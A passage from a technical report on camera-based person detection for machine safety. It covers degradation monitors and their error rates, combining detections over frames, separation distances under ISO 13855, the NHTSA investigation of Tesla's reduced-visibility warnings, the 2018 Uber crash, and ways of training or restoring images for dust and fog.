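The distance is S = 1 − z·μ. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.015 when they are 10 degrees apart, and 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart.

The crucial step is contrastive training. The software takes two unrelated photographs, such as a kitchen and a street, and applies the same random chain of degradations to both, for example blur followed by noise and compression. Training pulls the vectors of these two images together and pushes them away from the vectors of images with other degradations. Since the two photographs have little in common except their degradation, the network can succeed only by representing the degradation and ignoring the scene.

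For an image i and its partner j, the loss that training tries to reduce is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / T) ]

where k runs over all the other images in the batch, including j, and T is a constant that controls how strongly training concentrates on the most similar images. Suppose T is 0.5 and the batch contains the partner, with a similarity of 0.9, and two other images, with similarities of 0.1. The loss is 0.34. If one of the two others also had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would rise to 0.79, and training would push that image away.

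Becker and colleagues add deliberately difficult training cases by shrinking a degraded image and enlarging it again. The new version shows the same scene with slightly less detail, and the network must learn to tell the two images apart. Without these cases, the monitor did noticeably worse on strongly degraded images.

Halfway through training, the software starts computing the clean prototype, then updates it as a moving average. Developers don't have to collect examples of detector failures, which are rare and hard to label. To set τ, they run the monitor on clean validation images and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. A different camera may need a new threshold.

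The monitor leaves the detector unchanged because their training goals conflict. A good detector should be insensitive to the slight blur that the monitor must detect.

### AUROC and the results

Becker and colleagues measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher degradation score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean images score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and three degraded ones score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. The degraded image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, or 89 on a 100-point scale where guessing gives 50.

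The test used COCO images with a mixture of ImageNet-C corruptions, which differed from the degradations used in training. The table compares the monitor with several alternatives. BRISQUE, from 2012, measures image quality using only pixel statistics, and the likelihood model estimates how probable an image's features are.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
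| Likelihood model | 49.7 | 55.1 | 73.6 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| BRISQUE | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Degradation monitor (with YOLOv10-m) | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

At severity 1, the detector's confidence was hardly better than guessing. Even at severity 5, none of the uncertainty measures from the nine detectors exceeded 78, and BRISQUE, which doesn't use a detector, did better. The confidence result may also overstate how well confidence would work for a camera that watches an empty floor. Most COCO photographs contain objects, so a drop in confidence can reveal degradation, but on an empty floor there are no detections whose confidence could drop.

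An ordinary classifier trained to separate clean images from degraded ones, using the same kinds of degradation, came within about 3 points of the monitor at severity 1 and 7 points at severity 5. Training on degraded images therefore accounts for much of the improvement over the other methods, and the contrastive method adds a smaller but consistent gain.

The monitor also worked on new content. Becker and colleagues tested it without retraining on five other datasets, including street scenes and aerial views. AUROC ranged from 83 to 95 at severity 1 and from 97 to nearly 100 at severity 5.

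The monitor's performance varied widely between degradations, which the averages don't show. It separated noise, most blur and artificial fog from clean images almost perfectly, even at severity 1. For spatter, which imitates drops and dirt on the lens, AUROC was only 55 at severity 1 and 61 at severity 2, before rising to nearly 100 at severity 4. In a second set of degradations, AUROC for darkened images stayed between 49 and 51 up to severity 4, then rose to 98 at severity 5. If the lighting in a hall gradually failed, a monitor like this might give no useful warning until the image was very dark.

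Real weather was harder for the monitor than most artificial degradation. Becker and colleagues used driving images from three datasets and kept only those with strong, clearly visible weather effects. AUROC ranged from 64 in heavy rain to 91 in dense fog. Adding artificial weather to the monitor's training raised the results to between 72 and 97. In light snow, the monitor scored 51 without this extra training, which is close to chance, and 81 with it. A mine or foundry would probably need to train a monitor on images of its own dust or steam, and to test it on days with only a little of either.

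The share of degraded images that a monitor catches in operation depends on its threshold, so AUROC alone does not give it. If the scores of clean and degraded images were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the separability of the two groups. With a threshold that falsely flags 1 percent of clean images, a monitor with an AUROC of 97 would then catch about 64 percent of degraded images. At an AUROC of 89 it would catch about 28 percent, and at 64 only 3 or 4 percent. Real scores will deviate from this assumption, especially when a test mixes easy and difficult degradations, but a monitor with an AUROC of 97 can still miss many degraded images.

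### Poor input and missed objects

A degradation monitor flags poor images rather than predicting missed objects. Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's AUROC with the detector's loss of mAP for 24 types of degradation at five levels each. The rank correlation was 0.85, so degradations that were easier for the monitor to flag generally harmed the detector more. The linear correlation was only 0.41. Many degradations have an AUROC close to the maximum of 100, although some of them harm the detector much more than others.

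These correlations compare groups of images, and the monitor can still be wrong about a single image. It may flag an image in which the detector would have found every worker. For example, its AUROC for JPEG compression was almost 100 even at the lowest level. It may also accept an image because it is sharp, even though the detector misses a worker who is wearing an unfamiliar fire suit or standing behind pallets. A degradation monitor therefore does not protect against most misses caused by clutter.

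The monitor is also a trained network, with no simple rule that an engineer could check. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of conventional safety monitors, which helps make them highly reliable. One of their examples is a monitor that compares a mobile robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. An engineer can verify that comparison directly, whereas the evidence for a learned monitor, like the evidence for the detector, consists of test results. The learned monitor and the detector also share a camera and a backbone, so a fault in either shared part can affect both.

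### Nuisance stops

Suppose developers set the threshold so that the monitor falsely flags 1 percent of clean images, and the machine stops at every flag. At 10 images per second, the monitor checks 36,000 images an hour and triggers 360 false stops if the errors are independent, which no factory would accept. To limit false stops to one per eight-hour shift, the monitor could falsely flag only about 1 in 288,000 images.

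Such a low rate is hard to verify. The COCO validation set has 5,000 images, and even one false alarm among them would correspond to about seven stops an hour. If a monitor produced no false alarms in 864,000 independent images, the number in 24 hours of video, the developers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 288,000. In practice they would need far more video, because consecutive images are not independent.

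Developers can require several flags in a row before the machine stops. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, three consecutive false flags would occur about once every 28 hours if errors were independent. The rule delays a justified stop by 0.2 seconds, which adds to the stopping distance. It reduces false stops caused by random flicker in the score, but not those with lasting causes. Low sun on a wet floor, for example, could keep the score above the threshold and the machine stopped for several minutes.

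Raising the threshold reduces false stops but makes the monitor less sensitive. In the calculation above, a monitor with an AUROC of 97 catches about 64 percent of degraded images at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but would catch only about 4 percent at a rate of 1 in 288,000. Requiring flags over a longer period can recover some of this sensitivity if the degradation lasts, as a dust cloud usually does.

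A monitor can correctly report degradation and still stop production for no benefit, for example when a crusher raises a thin dust cloud every ten minutes but the detector still finds everyone. A milder response is often enough. Becker and colleagues suggest taking another image, adjusting the image processing or switching to a different model. A machine could also slow down until the air clears. Each option needs its own evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

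Cars have a similar problem with needless braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low. On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions about the opposite problem, cars that had kept driving into glare, fog or dust without an adequate warning.

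### The Tesla reduced-visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for supervising. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar, which can complement cameras in poor visibility, and relying on cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla distributed this system to new and existing cars as a software update.

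On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD switched on entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. By then the case covered nine crashes, including the fatal one, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency had also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*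 (2026) describes the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the warning was absent or too late. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the monitor therefore failed at the same time, leaving the driver as the only protection.

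A warning just before impact is of little use to a driver who has to notice it, look up and brake. A monitor in a robot cell could stop the arm directly and avoid this delay, but every false alarm would also stop the arm.

One of the two technical changes in Tesla's known replies is an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla began to develop it on 28 June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system.

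The second change is what Tesla calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it eliminates the degradation glare causes in its camera system. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. If so, it could preserve differences in brightness that image processing would discard, but not restore saturated pixels or remove photon noise. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update to the degradation detection system or which cars had it.

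The nine crashes do not yield a failure rate, because NHTSA has not published how far cars with FSD drove in glare, fog or dust, or how often the system warned drivers in time. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

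Much of Tesla's evidence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire reply, so no public version exists.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction such as fog after it first appears, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. For two versions of the software that triggers the warnings, it requests the threshold and the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The builder of an industrial machine would need the same figures to judge a degradation monitor.

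Several of NHTSA's questions are about the tradeoff between false alarms and misses. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less when it is unnecessary, but they may also overlook it when they need to take over.

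NHTSA also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but has not published its contents. It also asks whether a list of public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, is accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such statements may be slower to intervene when fog hides the road.

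Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false braking. As of early December 2026, there is no known recall, closure of the investigation or public reply from Tesla.

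## From missed frames to collisions: errors over time, delay and stopping distance

A worker who walks 3 metres through a danger zone at 1.6 metres per second appears in about 19 images from a camera that takes ten per second. The detector can miss the worker in several of them and the machine may still stop in time. A collision requires the detector to miss the worker in so many consecutive images that the machine no longer has enough distance to stop. Most tests report only the miss rate per image, which does not show how many misses occur in a row.

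*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, and examined separately the share of images in which the car detected the vehicle and the length of the gaps without a detection. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more. Even a car that detected the vehicle in few images could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

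### How software combines frames

The simplest way to combine frames is to stop the machine if the detector reports a person in any one of the last few images. Many systems also use a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time. For each new image, a typical tracker works as follows:

1. Predict where each known object should be now, from its last position and speed.
2. Match the detector's new boxes to these predictions.
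3. Correct each matched object's position, using both the prediction and the new box.
4. Start a new track for each box without a match, and keep each track without a match for a limited number of images.

Many trackers predict and correct using a Kalman filter, which weights each source of information by its reliability. Suppose the filter predicts that a worker is 5.0 metres away, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres, and the new box puts the worker at 5.6 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.6 metres. The new box gets a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.2, so the corrected distance is 5.12 metres.

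*Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that detectors often fail to find the same object in successive images even when little has moved. A tracker can bridge short gaps by estimating the missing object's position from earlier detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives an example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images per second, the detector has to miss the vehicle for 1.4 seconds to cause the crash.

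Predicted positions soon become unreliable, however. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, used a Kalman filter to track pedestrians in real video from raised outdoor cameras. In one scene, its predictions were typically off by 0.64 metres after 0.4 seconds and 1.46 metres after 2 seconds. Their tracker kept tracking a pedestrian through at most two missed detections.

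A tracker also needs at least one detection to start a track, so it cannot help protect a worker whom the detector has never found. Dropping a track too early is dangerous because a tracker that does so after the detector misses a crouching worker in nine images could mark the area around the worker as clear in less than a second.

### Fraunhofer IKS's nine-frame calculation

For the robot cell at Fraunhofer IKS, Kurzidem and colleagues calculated how many frames the software would have to combine to make their detector reliable enough. They started from its results on a deliberately hard test set, where it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, a rate they give as 0.2518. They aimed for fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a target they derived from performance level b, a reliability grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1.

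If the machine stops whenever the detector finds the person in at least one of n consecutive images, the system fails only when the detector misses the person in all n. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.2518ⁿ. That is 1.6 in 100,000 for eight images, which is still too high, and 0.4 in 100,000 for nine. The team concludes that combining nine consecutive images would meet the requirement without changing the detector.

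Kurzidem and colleagues add that this is possible only if the samples are statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors. Occlusion and unusual poses cause such errors in their test images. A worker who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in 50 images in much the same pose, and if that pose caused the first miss, it will probably cause many more. The calculation for nine frames therefore holds only under ideal conditions, and Kurzidem and colleagues then look for remedies for the systematic errors.

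### Misses that persist

A test on separate images cannot show whether a detector's misses are independent from one frame to the next. The table compares three detectors that all miss about 25 percent of people in a single image. The first misses people at random. The second misses 5 percent of easily visible people and 45 percent of poorly visible ones. The two groups are the same size, and misses within each group are independent. The third never detects 1 person in 100, and its misses among the other 99 are random.

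| Images combined | Random misses | Easy and hard cases | 1 in 100 always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| 15 | almost 0 | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

The last column never falls below 1 percent, however many images are taken, because more images of the same person do not help if the detector misses that person every time. In the middle column, nobody is impossible to detect, but raising the average miss rate to the ninth power still underestimates the chance of missing someone in all nine images by a factor of about 100. Almost all the remaining failures affect people in the hard group.

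Misses can also persist for a while and then end, for example when a worker walks past a stack of pallets. Suppose the detector has probability r of missing a person in one image if it missed the same person in the image before. The probability of nine misses in a row is then 0.2518 × r⁸. If r is 0.30 instead of 0.25, this probability is 1.7 in 100,000, which exceeds the Fraunhofer target. If r is 0.5, it is about 1 in 1,000, and if r is 0.9, it is about 1 in 9. Developers can estimate r from labelled video of people moving through the cell, but not from unrelated photographs.

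Some evaluations assume that a detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) simulates a traffic signal that adapts to pedestrians, and gives the detector a separate 26 percent chance of missing the pedestrian in each image. This method needs no labelled video, but its assumption of independence makes long runs of misses extremely rare.

Taiwo and Ekechi's results on real video suggest that misses persist. They placed simulated robots, each a disc with a radius of 30 centimetres, on a grid in two outdoor scenes and checked whether the camera system would have stopped a robot when a pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of it. They counted both moments of danger, sampled 2.5 times per second, and whole events, each lasting as long as one pedestrian stayed too close to one robot. They classed an event as missed if the system never issued a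 stop command during it.

| Scene | Dangerous moments missed | Whole events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zara01 | 56.7% | 806 of 1,778 (45%) |
| Hotel | 77.5% | 1,764 of 2,470 (71%) |

The events in Zara01 lasted 2.8 samples on average. If errors had been independent and every event had been that long, the system would have missed about 20 percent of them. Allowing for many shorter events might raise the figure to around 30 percent, but the system actually missed 45 percent. The samples were 0.4 seconds apart, and errors in consecutive images taken at ten per second would probably be even more correlated.

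These miss rates do not apply directly to a factory, because Taiwo and Ekechi used a standard detector without retraining it for the raised camera views. It found only 43 percent of the pedestrians in Zara01 and 26 percent in Hotel. In some of the missed moments, the system detected the pedestrian but placed them too far from the robot. In Zara01, missing position estimates accounted for 33.0 percentage points of the 56.7 percent miss rate, and wrong positions accounted for the other 23.7.

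A sounder calculation would use a separate miss rate for each condition. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a method for self-driving cars that starts with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in a given situation, then estimates how often each viewing condition occurs and how often the detector errs in it. They consider it reasonable to treat successive errors as independent in some conditions, such as rain or snow, but not when the cause is a car's reflective surface, which is present in every image. In a factory, it may likewise be reasonable to treat errors caused by drifting steam as independent, but not those caused by a worker's reflective fire suit.

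### From encounters to hours

The Fraunhofer calculation also compares the probability of missing one person throughout one encounter, 0.4 in 100,000, with a target expressed in failures per hour. To convert one into the other, developers need to know how often people enter the cell. With ten entries an hour, the expected number of failures is about 4 in 100,000 per hour, four times the limit. Eleven frames would be enough to meet the limit at that rate, but only if the misses were independent. If the detector misses 1 person in 100 in every image of the encounter, ten entries an hour lead to one failure every ten hours on average, 10,000 times the limit.

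A worker the system misses will not always be hurt, because the arm may be moving elsewhere. But the target limits failures of the safety function, whether or not anyone is injured.

Salvi and colleagues account for how often the dangerous situation arises by assuming that a car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 times an hour at 40 kilometres per hour. Their estimated miss rate is about 23 percent per image. If every miss led to a crash, which is their cautious assumption, the car would crash about 18 times an hour. If a crash instead required 14 consecutive misses, as in their tracker example, and the misses were independent, the car would crash about once in ten million hours. The true figure depends on how long misses last, which the rate per image does not measure.

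### False alarms over several frames

A system that accepts a detection in any one of several frames also accepts more false alarms. If the detector raises a false alarm in 1 percent of frames and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in nine frames is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 nine-frame periods, and about 350 of them would contain a false alarm.

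Requiring detections in two of the nine images would cut the share of periods with a false alarm to about 0.3 percent, but it would raise the probability of missing a person from 0.4 to about 11 in 100,000. Requiring two detections in eleven images would bring the probability of a miss back below 1 in 100,000, with false alarms in about 0.5 percent of the periods. On paper, adding two images is a small change that would make needless stops far less frequent.

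Persistent errors weaken this rule too. Overalls on a hook can look like a person in all eleven images and still stop the machine. A worker the detector finds in only one image, such as while stepping out from behind a pillar, no longer triggers a stop. The rule works best against brief errors, such as those from sensor noise.

### Delay and separation distance

While the software waits for a usable image, the worker keeps walking. The standard ISO 13855 specifies how far a protective device must be from the danger so that, as SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) explains, nobody can reach the hazard before the machine has it under control. The well-known form of its formula is

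S = K·T + C

Here S is the separation distance and K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for reaching with an arm. T is the total time from the triggering event until the machine stops, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the device before it responds.

The current November 2024 edition (ISO, 2024) has a more detailed formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives it as S = K·T + D_DS + Z. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation describes D_DS as the quantity previously called C. The new term Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that lose force.

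Suppose the camera and network need 0.2 seconds to process an image, the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, and C is 0.85 metres. The separation distance is then 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.85, or 1.97 metres. Nine frames at ten per second add 0.9 seconds, in which a worker walks 1.44 metres, so the distance grows to 3.41 metres. If the arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, the floor area that must stay clear grows from about 28 to 61 square metres, which removes much of the benefit of replacing a fence with a camera.

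The machine can stop at the first detection instead of waiting for all nine images. If misses are independent, that detection would usually come in the first or second image. But the reliability calculation includes people whom the detector finds only in the ninth image, so the distance has to allow for the full delay.

A faster camera shortens the delay. At 30 images per second, nine images take 0.3 seconds and add only 48 centimetres. But the worker moves just 5 centimetres between images instead of 16, so the pose, the background and the pallets in front change less. Misses are then more likely to persist from one image to the next, and nine images provide less independent evidence.

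The network's computing time also counts towards T. Pavlitska and colleagues list a late response as a separate hazard in self-driving cars, because the car may fail to brake or steer in time even if the detector is right. They attribute it to the heavy computing demands of deep networks, and note that methods for making networks smaller usually reduce accuracy or robustness. A larger backbone may find more people in dust, but if it takes 0.2 seconds longer, each person gets 32 centimetres closer before the machine reacts.

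Moving machines need more room because the hazard also approaches the person. Pilz gives an additional term for this in the 2024 edition, and the term includes the machine's starting speed multiplied by T. For a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second, an extra 0.9 seconds adds 1.8 metres for the vehicle's movement and 1.44 metres for the worker's.

Errors in the estimated position also reduce the distance available for stopping. In Zara01, Taiwo and Ekechi's best method typically misplaced detected pedestrians by 0.59 metres. When they set the robots to stop earlier, by a margin of twice the filter's estimated uncertainty, the share of dangerous moments missed fell from 56.7 to 37.9 percent, but the share of stop decisions that were justified also fell, from 64.5 to 27.3 percent. The margin could not help with pedestrians for whom the system had no position estimate.

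### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the failure unfolded over the last seconds, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres per hour.

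| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
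| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. A few positions would have shown her movement, however the software classified her. But it predicted movement largely from the object's class, and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

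The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software gave the operator no alert when the delay began. During that second, the car covered nearly 19 of the roughly 22 metres that remained.

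By the end of that second, the braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision. The software was designed not to use emergency braking merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and made the car brake even when braking can only soften the impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but at the time it was testing at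 no more than 40 kilometres per hour.

The robot cell at Fraunhofer IKS could have a similar problem, because its arm must stop for people but keep working near transport vehicles. If the detector labels a worker pushing a trolley as a person in some frames and a vehicle in others, a tracker that restarts at each change might never collect enough evidence to confirm a person. Designers could reduce this risk by tracking positions independently of class, and by stopping the arm for any object that the software has not consistently identified as a vehicle.

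### Causes outside perception

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The NTSB also described this inattention as a typical effect of automation, because people are poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works.

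Uber had done little to counter this effect. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017 and rarely checked the video from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed them to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

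The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's installation switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

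## What training and image restoration can recover

Combining frames does little to help detect a worker hidden by dust in every frame. Developers then have to improve detection in single images, either by training the network on dusty images or by using software to remove the dust from each image before the network analyses it. Both methods can help detect people whom the sensor recorded but the network missed.

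### Training on degraded images

Augmentation means altering the training images. Each time an image comes up in training, the software applies a random degradation at a random strength, and the network must still predict the original bounding boxes. The altered image needs no new labels because the objects in it stay in the same place.

In the earlier example, dust lowered a feature's average for people from 10 to 4, below the threshold of 5, while pallets stayed at 1 or less. Training on clean and dusty images together could move the threshold to about 2.5, which separates people from pallets in both. However, a coat with a value of 3 on a clear image would then cause a false alarm. A large network can avoid some of these false alarms by learning to recognise dust and to classify dusty images differently.

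The strength of the degradation added in training should vary. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated 666 driving scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. The densest fog has β = 0.06 per metre, as in the foggy hall example. Detectors trained on a mixture of densities did better than those trained on a single density, without using more data. *FogDrive* labels only vehicles, so the gain for detecting people is unknown.

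Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how much such training helped a university racing team whose car steers by traffic cones. They compared a detector trained on ordinary images with three successors also trained on artificial fog, rain, snow, shadow, glare, brightening and darkening. They scored each detector by the strength of the condition, from 0 to 100 percent, at which it first failed. The average score across the seven conditions rose from 83.9 to 89.6 percent after the first round of weather training, then fell slightly after two further rounds.

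Results varied widely by condition. Under glare, the score rose from 65 to 92.5 percent, while in rain and darkness it rose by only 2 to 5 points. In snow, the original detector reached 72.4 percent and the best of its successors only 69.7, although their training included snow. The first round also added pictures of orange cones, which the original training set had too few of, so weather training may not explain the whole gain.

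### The weather intensity at which detection fails

Pettersen and Zhu designed this score to find the point at which a detector becomes unreliable, which a benchmark with five fixed severity levels can only bracket. The test works as follows:

1. Run the detector on a clear photograph and note the object it recognises best.
2. Add artificial weather at 2.5 percent of full strength and run the detector again.
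3. Increase the strength in steps of 2.5 percent until the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the old one enough.
4. Record that strength and average it over all the photographs.

They applied the test to four general-purpose detectors, using 60 dashcam pictures and 40 from COCO. The table gives the average strength at first failure for two of the detectors.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s |
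|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70% | 61% |
| Rain | 62% | 40% |
| Snow | 37% | 15% |
| Shadow | 51% | 20% |
| Sun flare | 84% | 53% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25% |
| Darkening | 99% | 91% |

Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70 percent fog. For a safety function, that limit is much too high. It is an average with a standard deviation of 18 points, so detection fails in many images at lower fog levels. If the failure points were normally distributed, one image in ten would fail below 46 percent fog and one in a hundred below 27 percent. The test also tracks only the best-recognised object in each picture, while the worker most at risk may be one the detector barely recognises.

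The percentages are software settings that a plant cannot measure in its air. Some of the artificial weather is also crude. All four detectors' confidence scores dropped abruptly at the first 2.5 percent of snow and then recovered as the snow grew heavier, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. The software also simulates darkness by darkening a finished picture without adding photon noise, which probably explains part of the detectors' good results in the dark. A plant could run the same search on pictures taken in its own dust, use a laser instrument to record how much light gets through, and set the limit where the first failures occur.

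### Adapting a large detector cheaply

Retraining a whole detector for one site can damage what it already knows, as happened when the retrained infrared detector stopped finding anyone at low contrast. Pathak and colleagues propose a lighter method, which they call NN & TK0:

1. Freeze all the weights of the existing detector.
2. At each layer of the image backbone, add a grid of 32 by 32 trainable entries to the feature maps, stretched to fit the size of the layer.
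3. Add a small module that lets the layers exchange information.
4. Train only these additions.

Pathak and colleagues based their design on their finding that image noise does most of its damage in the early layers of the backbone. For a version of GLIP, their additions have 2.41 million trainable parameters, compared with 231.76 million for full retraining. They trained GLIP both ways on BDD-100K, then tested it on that dataset and on other images, including DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in bad weather.

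| Test images | Before | Full retraining | NN & TK0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, all conditions | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN, fog | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| DAWN, rain | 40.5 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| DAWN, sand | 49.8 | 45.2 | 49.5 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| COCO | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

Full retraining doubled the score on BDD-100K, the kind of images used in training, but lowered it on DAWN's images of fog, rain and sand. Much of the gain therefore came from fitting the model to BDD-100K, and little of it carried over to bad weather in other datasets. The light method gained less on BDD-100K. On DAWN it lost almost nothing, but its improvements were only 1 or 2 points.

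The collapse on COCO would matter less in a factory. Most of COCO's 80 classes never appear in driving data, and a person detector does not need to recognise household appliances. Still, the light method also lost 13 points on COCO. Without the module that connects the layers, it lost 3 points, but it then scored only 45.1 on BDD-100K.

### Removing haze before detection

Restoration leaves the detector as it is and changes the picture. For fog and dust, it solves the haze formula for the clear-air brightness J:

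J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

The camera supplies only I, so the software has to estimate A, the brightness of the fog, and t, the share of light that gets through, which differs from pixel to pixel. A classic method, the dark channel prior, assumes that every small patch of a clear picture contains something nearly black in at least one colour, so any brightness in the darkest pixel of the patch must come from the fog. If A is 200 and the darkest value in a patch is 150, t is 1 − 150/200, or 0.25. A pixel with a value of 170 becomes (170 − 150)/0.25, or 80.

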